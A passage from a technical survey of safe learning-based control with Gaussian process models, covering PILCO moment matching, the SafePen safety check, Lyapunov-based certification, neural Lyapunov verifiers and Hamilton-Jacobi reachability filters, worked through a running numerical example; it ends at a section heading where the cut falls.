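Let the current state have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its variance is v = 0.25. Moment matching needs two averages, and both have exact formulas:

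E[exp(−(x − 1)²)] = 1/√(1 + 2v) = 0.816

E[exp(−2(x − 1)²)] = 1/√(1 + 4v) = 0.707

The mean of g is 0.297 × 0.816 = 0.243. Its variance is the average of σ², which is 1 − 0.990 × 0.707 = 0.300, plus the variance of μ(x), which is 0.297² × (0.707 − 0.816²) = 0.004. The next state therefore has a mean of 0.95 + 0.243 = 1.19 and a variance of 0.95² × 0.25 + 0.304 = 0.53, or a standard deviation of 0.73. The covariance between x and g, which in general adds a further term to this variance, is zero here because the measurement lies at the mean of x. PILCO would now treat the next state as Gaussian and repeat the calculation.

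An alternative, linearisation, evaluates the GP only at the mean of the state. Here that is x = 1, the one place where the GP's uncertainty is low, so the predicted standard deviation is only 0.49. Deisenroth and colleagues found linearisation five to ten times faster than moment matching, but its success rate on the cart and pendulum was only about 83%. They attribute this to its overconfident predictions.

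For safety, the tails of the distribution matter most. The estimated chance that the next state violates |x| ≤ 3 is about 0.015% with linearisation, 0.65% with moment matching, and about 1.4% with numerical integration of the GP's actual prediction. Moment matching gets the mean and variance exactly right but underestimates the risk by about half, because the true distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The heavier tails come from states far from the measurement, where the GP's predictions are uncertain.

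### Why the policy has to be linear or radial-basis

In the example, the policy changed 1.2x to 0.95x. In general, the input u is also uncertain, and PILCO needs formulas, differentiable with respect to θ, for the mean and variance of u and its covariance with the state.

If the state has mean m and covariance Σ, a linear policy u = Ax + b gives a control input with mean exactly Am + b and covariance exactly AΣAᵀ. A radial-basis policy is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps placed around the state space, and the average of each bump over a Gaussian state also has an exact formula. The GP's squared-exponential kernel is a Gaussian bump too, which is why the averages needed for the model's predictions can also be computed exactly.

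PILCO also has to enforce the motor's limits with a function whose average over a Gaussian can be calculated. It passes the policy's output through a combination of sine waves that stays between −1 and 1, then multiplies the result by the largest permitted input. Sines are convenient because the average of sin(x) over a Gaussian with mean m and variance v is exp(−v/2) sin(m).

This method can't handle a general neural network policy exactly. The average of a tanh unit over a Gaussian has no closed-form formula. A single ReLU unit has one, but its output isn't Gaussian, so each later layer would need a further approximation. The policy class is therefore limited by which integrals have closed-form formulas, and no safety argument requires this limit.

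The restriction to linear and radial-basis policies still allows useful controllers. Deisenroth and colleagues used 50 radial basis functions with 305 parameters in total for the cart and pendulum, and 100 with 812 parameters for a double pendulum, far more parameters than SafeOpt's grid could handle. PID controllers, the most common type in industry, fit the restriction too because they are linear in the error, its sum over time and its rate of change. *Model-Based Policy Search for Automatic Tuning of Multivariate PID Controllers* (2017) applied PILCO to them. Engineers can also restrict only a simple backup policy while training an unrestricted one, as Goodall (2026) does in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*.

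Computing time also limits this method. The time for one step of moment matching grows with the square of the number of data points and, when the GP predicts every state coordinate, roughly with the cube of the number of coordinates. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximate GP after 300 points.

### Checking a policy before running it

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, turned these predictions into a safety check. Their requirement is that the state stays in a safe region S at every step of a run with at least a chosen probability. They estimate this probability, Q, by multiplying the predicted probabilities for the individual steps:

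Q(θ) ≈ Pr(x(1) ∈ S) × Pr(x(2) ∈ S) × … × Pr(x(T) ∈ S)

The product would be exact if the steps were independent. They aren't, but this matters little. If each of 50 steps is safe with probability 0.998, the product is 0.905, and the true probability that all 50 are safe is between 0.90 and 0.998. It is 0.998 if the same few runs are unsafe at every step. Errors in the individual probabilities matter more.

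The SafePen algorithm searches for a policy that maximises R + ξQ, where R is the expected reward and ξ is the weight on safety. Before running the policy, SafePen compares Q with the required probability. If Q is too low, SafePen increases ξ and searches again without running the policy. If Q is well above the required probability, it runs the policy and reduces ξ for the next round to put more weight on performance.

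How easy Q is to compute depends on the shape of S. A half-space, such as "the temperature stays below 20.5 °C", needs only one value of the normal distribution function, however many coordinates the state has. Suppose the predicted temperature is 20.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C at each of 48 steps. The limit is three standard deviations above the prediction, so the risk of exceeding it is 0.13% per step and about 6% over the run. A check that allows a 5% risk would reject the policy.

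The probability of being inside a box is a product of such terms if the coordinates are uncorrelated. Otherwise it takes numerical integration, which is quick in a few dimensions. The probability of being outside the box is one minus that. For a region with many flat faces, adding up the risks of crossing each face gives an upper bound on the total risk, though often a loose one. There is no elementary formula for the probability of hitting a round obstacle or leaving a winding road. An engineer can draw a square around the round obstacle, but this forbids 27% more area than necessary.

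Polymenakos and colleagues tested SafePen on three simulated tasks and compared it with a version of PILCO that uses a fixed penalty for unsafe states. In the first, a car must cross a junction without meeting another car, so the unsafe region is a rectangle in the two cars' positions. In the second, one air supply heats two rooms, and the colder room must warm from 15 °C towards 20 °C while the other stays below 20.5 °C. In the third, a swimming robot with eight state coordinates must keep the angles of its two joints within limits. The heating controller was linear, and the other two were radial-basis policies.

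| Task and method | Violations | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, fixed penalty weight 1 | 614 collisions in 720 trials | cost 5.06 |
| Junction, fixed penalty weight 10 | 32 in 720 | cost 9.87 |
| Junction, fixed penalty weight 20 | 81 in 720 | cost 9.96 |
| Junction, SafePen | 30 in 526 | cost 8.89 |
| Heating, PILCO without a penalty | 4.5 of 5 trials on average | error 0.94 °C |
| Heating, fixed penalty weight 2 | 0 of 5 | error 1.24 °C |
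| Heating, SafePen | 0 of 5 | error 0.95 °C |
| Swimmer, fixed penalty weight 1 | 7.4 of 10 trials on average | reward 10.63 |
| Swimmer, fixed penalty weight 10 | 0.3 of 10 | reward 4.80 |
| Swimmer, SafePen | 1.0 of 10 | reward 7.63 |

A well-chosen fixed penalty is about as safe as SafePen. At the junction, a weight of 10 led to collisions in 4.4% of trials and SafePen in 5.7%. But finding that weight on a real car would cause many collisions, because a weight of 1 led to collisions in 85% of trials and a weight of 20 was worse than 10. In a separate comparison, a fixed weight of 5 led to 36 collisions in 240 trials. Adding the check, and increasing the weight whenever a policy failed it, reduced this to no collisions in 138 trials.

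The allowed risk was 10% per trial for the junction and the swimmer, and 5% for the heating. On average, SafePen stayed within these limits, though it reached the limit for the swimmer. The simulators for the junction and the heating had linear dynamics, where Gaussian predictions work best, so the swimmer is the hardest of the three tests.

Unlike SafeOpt, SafePen doesn't start from a known safe controller, so nothing protects its first trials. It started with one random trial for the junction task, 72 hours of data for the heating task and ten random trials for the swimmer. The swimmer's violation counts exclude those ten trials.

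### When the predicted probability is wrong

SafePen's Q is an estimate, and the method does not bound its error. Opinions differ on the direction of that error. Deisenroth and colleagues describe moment matching as typically conservative, but acknowledge that PILCO treats model uncertainty as independent noise at each step, which can understate the uncertainty. A wrong mass, for example, shifts the prediction in the same direction at every step. Over ten steps, a constant error of 0.1 adds up to 1.0, while independent errors of that size typically add up to about 0.3.

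*Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes* (Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) constructs a system on which moment matching fails badly. Each step maps a state x between −1 and 1 to x⁴ with the sign of x, which pulls it quickly towards zero, and leaves any state outside that range unchanged. If the initial state has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6, about 20% of trajectories start outside the range and stay there. At every step, moment matching spreads the probability over a single bell curve, much of which lies between −1 and 1, so it soon predicts that practically all trajectories are at zero.

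They therefore derived a bound that doesn't assume any shape for the distribution. It surrounds the predicted trajectory x̂(t) with a box of half-width K(t) at each step. With f for the GP's random dynamics and e(t) for the distance between the state and the prediction, the bound is

Pr(e(t+1) > K(t+1)) ≤ Pr(sup |x̂(t+1) − f(x)| > K(t+1)) × Pr(e(t) ≤ K(t)) + Pr(e(t) > K(t))

where the supremum covers all states x in the current box. In words, the state can be outside the next box either because it had already left the current one or because some state in the current box leads outside. If the first risk is 4% and the second is 2%, the new risk is at most 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.96, or about 5.9%. The algorithm chooses the smallest next box that keeps the risk below the permitted level. If all the boxes lie inside the safe region, the policy passes.

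The boxes can grow quickly. For a simulated car that rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the 90% bound widened over five actions from 0.020 to 0.225 for position and from 0.020 to 0.595 for velocity. Of 1,000 simulated trajectories, 91.6% stayed inside the boxes. The boxes can shrink with a stabilising controller, as they did for a two-coordinate nonlinear system with a policy trained by PILCO. In a three-coordinate system, however, the bound on one coordinate stayed constant even though that coordinate was converging.

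Polymenakos and colleagues suggest replacing SafePen's check with this bound. Searching for the worst state in a box can take time exponential in the number of state coordinates. The bound has weaker requirements for the policy than moment matching does, because it needs only the largest and smallest input the policy can produce in a box. Linear and radial-basis policies have simple formulas for these values, and for neural networks an engineer can at least compute outer limits on them.

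The bound applies to trajectories of the GP. It holds for the real machine only if the true dynamics behave like a random function drawn from that GP, with the right kernel settings. In *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) bound the difference between the GP and the machine using a confidence bound that requires a known limit B on the RKHS norm. They divide the safe region into cells and compute upper and lower limits on the probability of moving from each cell to every other. These give limits on the probability of staying safe from any starting state, even over an unlimited time. The controller has to choose from a finite list of inputs or control laws. With 50 intervals per coordinate, two coordinates give 2,500 cells and four give more than six million.

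### Sampling trajectories for general policies

Sampling trajectories, instead of using formulas for their distribution, removes the restriction on the policy. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021) does this in an algorithm called MC-PILCO. The algorithm draws many initial states, known as particles, and moves each one forward by evaluating the policy at that state and drawing the next state from the GP. The average cost over all particles estimates J. This works with any kernel and any policy that a computer can evaluate and differentiate, including a neural network.

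To get a gradient, MC-PILCO computes each random step as μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. When the values of ε are held fixed, every particle's path is a differentiable function of θ. Sampling also preserves the shape of the distribution. In the one-step example, about 14 of 1,000 particles would violate the constraint, while moment matching predicts six or seven.

MC-PILCO needs considerable computing time because every gradient step simulates all the particles over the whole horizon. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Non-Linear Trajectory Optimization* (2025) identifies this as the method's drawback. Moment matching also gives smoother gradients and fewer local optima than particles do, according to *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016). *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based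 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nevertheless applies MC-PILCO to a harder task, learning a global policy for a double pendulum with fewer motors than joints.

Ruling out rare violations takes many particles. If none of n independent particles violates the constraint, an engineer can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 trajectories without a violation. These must be new trajectories, because the search has already fitted the policy to the ones it used. Drawing a new error at every step also treats model uncertainty as noise, the same mistake PILCO makes. One remedy is to draw an entire function from the GP and use it for the whole trajectory. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) does this and compares the results with moment matching on the cart and pendulum.

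## Certifying stability for Lipschitz policies

The checks in the previous section cover a run of fixed length. A pump that runs for years needs a guarantee with no end date, and a longer forecast doesn't provide one, because the uncertainty usually grows with every step. Lyapunov functions make the forecast unnecessary, because if a suitable quantity falls in a single step from every state in a region, it keeps falling for as long as the system runs. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) combined this classical result with a GP's confidence bound. Their proof covers any policy with a known Lipschitz constant, including neural networks with more than a thousand parameters, and it holds during and after learning.

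### The decrease condition

A Lyapunov function v assigns a number to every state. It is zero at the target, x = 0, and positive everywhere else. The level set V(c) contains all states with v(x) ≤ c. If the dynamics f and the policy π are continuous and

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every state in V(c) except the target, then V(c) is a region of attraction. The state can't leave V(c), because v would have to rise above c. Nor can v level off at some positive value. Among the states with v between that value and c, the decrease has a smallest size, and this size is greater than zero.

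For a pendulum that a motor holds upright, the Lyapunov function v has to combine the tilt angle and the speed. The angle alone doesn't work, because a pendulum that is nearly upright but moving fast will tilt further before it comes back.

In the running example, let the policy be u = −0.4x, cut off at ±0.5, and let v(x) = |x|. Berkenkamp and colleagues require a differentiable v, but x² meets that requirement and falls at the same states. With a perfect model, the policy multiplies the state by 0.8 up to |x| = 1.25. Beyond that, the motor pushes at full force and the next value of |x| is 1.2|x| − 0.5. The next value of |x| is therefore smaller than the current one whenever 0 < |x| < 2.5.

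Now suppose the model error can be anything up to e = 0.1. In the worst case, the next value of |x| is 0.8|x| + 0.1 near the centre, which is a decrease only if |x| > 0.5. Further out it is 1.2|x| − 0.4, which is a decrease only if |x| < 2. The decrease is therefore guaranteed only for 0.5 < |x| < 2, so a state that starts with |x| < 2 ends up within about 0.5 of the target. It may not converge to zero, because a constant error of 0.1 would hold a state at 0.5 forever.

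A proof of convergence needs an error bound that shrinks to zero at the target. Suppose the engineer also knows that |g(x)| ≤ 0.1|x|. Near the target, the next value of |x| is then at most 0.9|x|, and all states with |x| < 2 are in the region of attraction.

### Checking a learned model on a grid

With a GP model, the next state is uncertain, and so is the value of v there. The confidence bound places the next state within βσ of the prediction μ. If L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, the value of v at the next state is at most

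U(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u)

If U(x, π(x)) < v(x), then v falls for every model error inside the band. A computer can't test this inequality at infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test it on a grid. Every state lies within τ of some grid point, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate.

The test has to be stricter than the decrease condition, to allow for the states between grid points. Consider a move from a grid point to a state at distance τ. The policy's input changes by at most L_π τ, so the state and input together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and v at the next state by at most L_v times that. The value of v at the current state changes by at most L_v τ. Adding the last two changes gives the grid margin:

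m = (L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v)τ

If U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − m at every grid point in V(c), then V(c) is a region of attraction of the real system with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the running example, L_v = 1 and L_f = 1.2 if we ignore the slope of g. With τ = 0.01 and L_π = 0.4, the margin is 0.027. Suppose the GP predicts zero model error at x = 1, with σ = 0.05. For β = 2, the upper limit U is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is below 1 − 0.027, so the grid point passes. For the β of 6.6 computed earlier, U is 1.13 and the grid point fails. With β = 2 throughout, the test certifies a decrease at grid points with |x| between about 0.63 and 1.87, a little narrower than the true range of 0.5 to 2.

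A steep policy makes the margin much larger. The policy u = −50x, again cut off at ±0.5, switches from full force in one direction to full force in the other as the state moves by 0.02. Despite model errors of up to 0.1, it brings the state closer to zero from anywhere with |x| between 0.27 and 2, by as much as 0.32 in a step. But its margin is 0.62, so it fails the test at every grid point, and the grid would have to be at least twice as fine for it to pass anywhere. The method therefore restricts policies to those with a moderate Lipschitz constant. For a neural network, the known upper bound on L_π is often far above the true value, which makes the margin larger than it needs to be.

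Like SafeOpt's grid of gains, this grid becomes too large for systems with many dimensions. If every state coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and τ = 0.01, two coordinates need 40,000 grid points and four need about 26 billion. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest refining the grid only where necessary. They also point out that the check doesn't have to run in real time, because the system can keep using the last certified policy indefinitely.

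### Updating the policy and collecting data

In the idealised version of the algorithm, each update finds the Lipschitz policy with the largest certified level set. Nobody can solve this problem in general, and its solution might perform badly, since it ignores performance. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore adjust the policy by gradient descent to minimise the sum, over all grid points, of

r(x, u) + ηJ(μ(x, u)) + λ(U(x, u) − v(x) + m), where u = π(x)

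Here r is the cost of the current step, J is the estimated cost of all later steps and η is a discount factor. The last term rises as the policy gets closer to failing the grid test, and λ sets its weight. Because m contains L_π, this term also penalizes steep policies. The algorithm then fixes the policy and looks for the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes. If the region has shrunk, the engineer can return to the previous policy.

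To learn more about the dynamics, the system has to try inputs that its policy would not choose. An input u is safe to try at a state x in V(c) if U(x, u) ≤ c, because the next state is then still in V(c) and the certified policy can bring it back. The input doesn't have to reduce v.

In the running example, the policy u = −0.4x keeps the set |x| ≤ 1.9 invariant. At x = 1, the system can safely try every input the motor can produce, including full force outwards. At x = 1.5, it can try any input that doesn't push outwards, and at x = 1.8, it has to push inwards with at least 0.36. Among all safe state-input pairs, the algorithm chooses the one for which v at the next state is most uncertain.

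If β is set to its proven value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system never leaves its true region of attraction during learning. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm also certifies everything that an ideal competitor could. The competitor has the same starting set and Lipschitz constants, and can learn the value of v at the next state to within ε. The number of measurements grows with the number of grid points and with 1/ε². This part of the theorem assumes that the system can reach any state in the region on demand, which real machines often can't do.

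### Where the restrictions enter

The engineer has to supply v, because the algorithm doesn't search for it. For a mechanical system, the energy is a good candidate. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the total future cost of a policy. If every step spent away from the target has a positive cost, the total future cost falls by that amount at each step. A poor choice of v can make the certified region much smaller than the true one, but it doesn't make the method unsafe, because the grid test still has to succeed.

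The grid margin is one reason the method needs an initial stabilising policy. Close to the target, v(x) is smaller than m, so no grid point there can pass the test, however good the model is. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore count the initial policy's inputs near the target as passing from the start.

The policy, v and the grid test all use the exact state, so the method requires sensors that measure all of it. Schoellig and colleagues call learning from partial measurements particularly challenging, because it often requires estimating the state and identifying the system at the same time.

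The dynamics also have to be deterministic. The proof allows for noise in the measurements that train the GP, but the same input in the same state must always lead to the same next state. Random disturbances at every step would, like the constant error in the running example, stop v from continuing to decrease near the target. If the disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as Gaussian ones can, one of them will eventually push the system out of any bounded region.

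Finally, safety here means convergence to one state, so the method does not suit a robot that walks or patrols a building, since such a robot never settles in one state. The method can also handle a state constraint if the engineer chooses c small enough for V(c) to lie inside the permitted states.

### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on the simulated pendulum described in the first section, whose motor is too weak to stop it from falling once it has tilted too far. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units each. The initial policy was optimal for the inaccurate prior model, but it pushed too weakly to stabilise more than a small region.

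After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy performed far better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

Unlike the algorithm in the exploration theorem, the one in the experiment found the policy by gradient descent, tried only inputs close to those of the current policy, and certified new inputs directly from the GP's band instead of expanding the safe set with Lipschitz constants. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that this algorithm will explore everything within reach. The changes don't affect safety, because the algorithm still certifies each region before using it. The experiment also used local Lipschitz constants for v, which are as valid as a global one and give a smaller margin. However, it fixed β at 2, which weakens the safety guarantee, as it did for SafeOpt.

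### Replacing the grid with algebra

*Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (Devonport, Yin and Arcak, 2020) computes both the Lyapunov function and the initial policy, so the engineer doesn't have to supply either. The method also doesn't need a grid or a Lipschitz constant.

Their method uses the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². Finding such a decomposition for a given polynomial is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. If the dynamics, the policy and v are all polynomials, the decrease condition becomes a condition on the sign of a polynomial, and one decomposition proves it for all states in the region.

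The learned part of the model has to be polynomial too, so they use a GP with the kernel

k(x, y) = α₁²xᵀy + α₂²(xᵀy)² + … + α_p²(xᵀy)^p

With this kernel, the GP's prediction is a polynomial of degree p and its variance is one of degree 2p. The kernel has no constant term, so both are zero at x = 0. The error band therefore shrinks to zero at the target, as a proof of convergence requires. The engineer must know that the real system has an equilibrium there.

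Searching for v and the policy together is hard because the decrease condition multiplies one by the other, which makes the problem nonconvex. Devonport and colleagues instead hold v fixed and look for the policy with the largest region, then hold the policy fixed and improve v, and repeat. The search starts from a linear controller for the linearised model. It may not find the best solution, but any solution it finds comes with a proof of stability.

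The method was tested on a simulated pendulum whose motor can't bring it back from more than 30 degrees. Before any data was collected, the method certified a policy that could recover from rest at up to 4.5 degrees on either side. The pendulum then explored from an initial angle of 3 degrees, with the controller choosing inputs that led towards uncertain states while v kept falling. With the data from this single run, the certified range grew to 16.5 degrees on either side.

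The initial policy's safety depends on the assumptions about the model error built into the kernel. Devonport and colleagues also multiplied σ by a constant 3 instead of the proven factor. Their confidence bound covers a polynomial approximation of the model error, but not the small difference between the two. They acknowledge that the method can't learn dynamics with sudden jumps, such as a foot hitting the ground.

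Sum-of-squares problems grow quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 8 requires a matrix with 35 rows if it has three variables, and 1,820 rows if it has twelve. Polynomial policies are also less flexible than neural networks. But the polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0 exactly describe a ReLU unit, y = max(0, x). *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) examines the limitations of an existing procedure that uses such descriptions to search for Lyapunov functions.

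### Neural Lyapunov functions

Engineers can also use a neural network as the Lyapunov function v and train it together with a neural policy. Training alone does not prove stability, because v may decrease at every sampled state and still increase somewhere between them. Most methods therefore search for states where the decrease condition fails, add these counterexamples to the training data, and repeat until they find no more. A separate program, the verifier, must then prove that no counterexamples remain.

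This work allows more policies and Lyapunov functions than the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, but most of it assumes that the engineer knows the dynamics exactly.

Early methods used general-purpose solvers. Satisfiability solvers such as dReal can handle many kinds of nonlinear formula but become slow when several networks are involved. Mixed-integer programming handles ReLU networks better, but the engineer has to approximate the dynamics with piecewise-linear functions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, a verifier built for neural networks, avoids both problems. It works on formulas made of common operations such as multiplication, sine and ReLU. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and combines these into one linear lower bound on the whole formula. If the bound is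 positive everywhere in a box of states, so is the formula. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the smaller boxes, where linear bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once.

The running example shows why linear bounds help. With the policy u = −0.4x and model errors of up to 0.1, the guaranteed decrease at a positive state x is

F(x) = min(0.4x, 0.5) − 0.2x − 0.1

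On the interval from 0.6 to 1.9, the straight line 0.12 + 0.2x never rises above the first term.

The line meets that term only at the two ends. Replacing the term with the line cancels x and leaves F(x) ≥ 0.02, so a single box proves the decrease for the whole interval. The grid test with τ = 0.01 would need about 65 points here, and its margin would make it fail near both ends. Simpler verifiers bound each term separately, without using the fact that both contain the same x. Their lower bound on F would be −0.24, so they would have to split the interval.

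This kind of verifier doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the policy, because it calculates how much the formula can vary inside each box. Steep policies still take longer to verify because they need smaller boxes. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore penalises large network weights during training.

Yang and colleagues also certify larger regions. Earlier methods required v to fall everywhere in a box B, then certified the largest level set that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues require v to fall only at states with v(x) < ρ, and the next state to lie in B. The certified region is then the part of B where v(x) < ρ, which can extend to the edges of the box. In their example, the policy shrinks both coordinates by 10% per step, v is the squared distance from the target, and B is a square. The older method certifies only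 the circle inside the square, while the new one certifies the whole square, which is 27% larger. In six dimensions, the region certified by the new method is about 12 times as large.

They compared α,β-CROWN with Wu and colleagues' 2023 mixed-integer method on the same trained networks. For a pendulum, the older method took 7.8 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 11.3, mostly to start up. For a cart and pole with four state coordinates, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and the older method took 448. For a simplified aircraft with six, α,β-CROWN took 217 seconds and the older method took 1,935. The older software had mistakenly skipped parts of the aircraft's region, so both aircraft times cover only the parts it checked.

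### Results from 2025 and 2026

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extended α,β-CROWN to continuous time, where the decrease condition contains the gradient of v. On the systems they could verify, the extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. Counterexamples can repair a policy that almost works, but they rarely produce one from scratch, so earlier methods relied on carefully tuned starting policies. Their method first trains v to approximate a function that rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. It takes training states from both sides of the estimated edge and enlarges the training box when converging trajectories pass outside it. For the cart with a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the box, so random sampling would have missed it almost entirely.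 The certified regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than those of earlier methods.

The neural v in this method isn't exactly zero at the target, so the proof leaves out a small set around the target. It shows that every trajectory enters this set and stays there, much as we could only show in the running example that the state ends up within about 0.5 of zero. This is good enough for many machines. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) adds a separate argument for the region close to the target. It trains a neural controller from data to hold an iron ball in the air with a magnet, a system with three state coordinates. dReal verified the Lyapunov conditions, and stability close to the target followed because the eigenvalues of the linearised system all had negative real parts. Another option is to build v partly from a simple function. *Region of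 Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural network to a quadratic function and verifies the result with a satisfiability solver.

Training can also make verification easier. The linear bounds of α,β-CROWN are differentiable, so an engineer can train the networks to improve the bounds. According to Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial, this made a controller for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone. Verification can still end without an answer if time runs out before the boxes are small enough.

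The tutorial also gives a condition for systems with bounded disturbances w. Suppose that at every state with v(x) ≤ ρ in the box, the next state stays in the box and

v(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)v(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds ν. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, the state never leaves the region. In the running example, the policy u = −0.4x gives κ = 0.2 near the centre, and the disturbance is the model error, with ν = 0.1. The ratio is 0.5, the same value as before. An engineer could treat a GP's error band as the disturbance in this way and combine a learned model with a neural Lyapunov function. The result would be a proof that the state stays in the region, without a proof that it converges to the target.

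When random disturbances are unbounded, a region of attraction can only be probabilistic. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends neural Lyapunov functions to this case. Verifiers can also prove contraction, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other. Contraction suits tasks where the system follows a moving reference rather than a single target state.

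### Controllers that don't measure the full state

Yang and colleagues also certified controllers that receive only partial information about the state, which they describe as a first for neural controllers. They train a third network, an observer, to estimate the state from sensor readings. At each step, the observer predicts the next state from the known dynamics and corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected readings. The Lyapunov function then depends on both the true state and the estimation error, and it must fall until both reach their targets. This typically doubles the number of dimensions the verifier must cover.

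| System | What the controller measures | Dimensions | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The pendulum's motor could produce only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, whereas earlier neural methods had allowed more than eight times that torque. The quadrotor's lidar measured the distance to the ground along six rays and cut off readings at 5 metres. Sum-of-squares methods can't handle such a sensor because its readings aren't polynomials in the state.

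The proof assumes exact dynamics and noise-free sensors, so the only uncertainty is where the system starts. Yang and colleagues describe their systems as moderate-dimensional and would like to handle sensor data from images and point clouds next.

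## Filters from reachability analysis: any policy, few state dimensions

A Lyapunov certificate holds for only one policy, so the engineer has to verify the policy again whenever learning changes it. A safety filter avoids this by checking each control input the policy proposes, at every step. The filter passes the input on if a safe controller could still take over afterwards, and otherwise applies a safe input. The proof covers only the filter, so the policy can be a neural network of any size, trained or untrained, and can change from one step to the next.

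The filter needs the set of states from which a safe controller could still take over. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes this set by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. It treats safety as a game between the controller and the model error, and assumes that the error always takes the most harmful value within its bounds.

### The worst future margin

Let l(x) be the margin by which state x satisfies the constraint, with negative values for violations. In the running example, l(x) = 3 − |x|. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin along the trajectory from x when the controller always picks the best input and the model error always takes its worst value. Some controller can guarantee that the constraint holds forever from x if and only if V(x) ≥ 0.

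The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest one from the next state onwards, which gives the recursion

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_g V(f(x, u, g)) }

where f(x, u, g) is the next state, here 1.2x + u + g. A computer can start with V = l and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, V(x) is the worst margin over the next k steps. With e = 0.1, the value at x = 2.5 turns negative in the fourth round, matching the violation at the fourth step in the first section. The set where V ≥ 0 shrinks from |x| ≤ 3 to |x| ≤ 2.83 after one round and |x| ≤ 2.16 after ten. It converges to |x| ≤ 2, the largest control-invariant set from the first section.

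For models in continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation:

min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

Here d is the model error and f is the rate at which the state changes. A solver computes V backwards from the end time T, where V equals the present margin. As T grows, V stops depending on t inside the safe set.

### The switching rule

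The same calculation also provides the safe controller. At each state, it applies the input κ(x) that maximises the worst value of V at the next state. If the learned policy proposes π(x), the filter applies

- π(x), if V(f(x, π(x), g)) ≥ 0 for every permitted error g;
- κ(x), otherwise.

At x = 1.8 in the running example, the next state is at most 2.26 + u. It must not exceed 2, so the filter passes inputs from −0.5 to −0.26 and replaces larger ones. If the policy proposes −0.1, the filter applies −0.5. At x = 1.0, even full force outwards leads to 1.8 at most, so the filter passes every input the motor can produce. The same holds up to |x| = 1.17. At |x| = 2, the filter passes only full force inwards, because no other input is safe.

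An input of −0.26 would also have been safe and closer to what the policy proposed. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, prefer κ(x) because it gives the largest predicted increase in V, which helps if the model is wrong. They work in continuous time, where the rule is simpler. The policy has control while V(x) > 0, and κ takes over when V(x) reaches zero. The filter doesn't need to check one step ahead, because the state can't jump across the edge of the safe set.

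SafeOpt and the Lyapunov method of Berkenkamp and colleagues both need a safe controller to start with. Reachability analysis needs only an initial bound on the model error, and it computes a safe controller if that bound is small enough for a safe set to exist.

### A Gaussian process for the error bound

In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues proposed learning the bound from data while the system operates. They assume the model error d(x) depends on the state but not the input. They fit a GP to noisy samples of d(x) and take μ(x) ± 2σ(x) as the range of permitted errors at each state. A solver then recomputes V and κ on a grid of states, and the process repeats with each new batch of data.

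Fisac and colleagues extended this framework and used 95% intervals, which hold at each state separately rather than jointly across all states. Neither study requires a known bound on the RKHS norm, and both refit the kernel's hyperparameters to every batch of data. Their guarantees therefore depend on how accurate the GP model is.

### When measurements contradict the model

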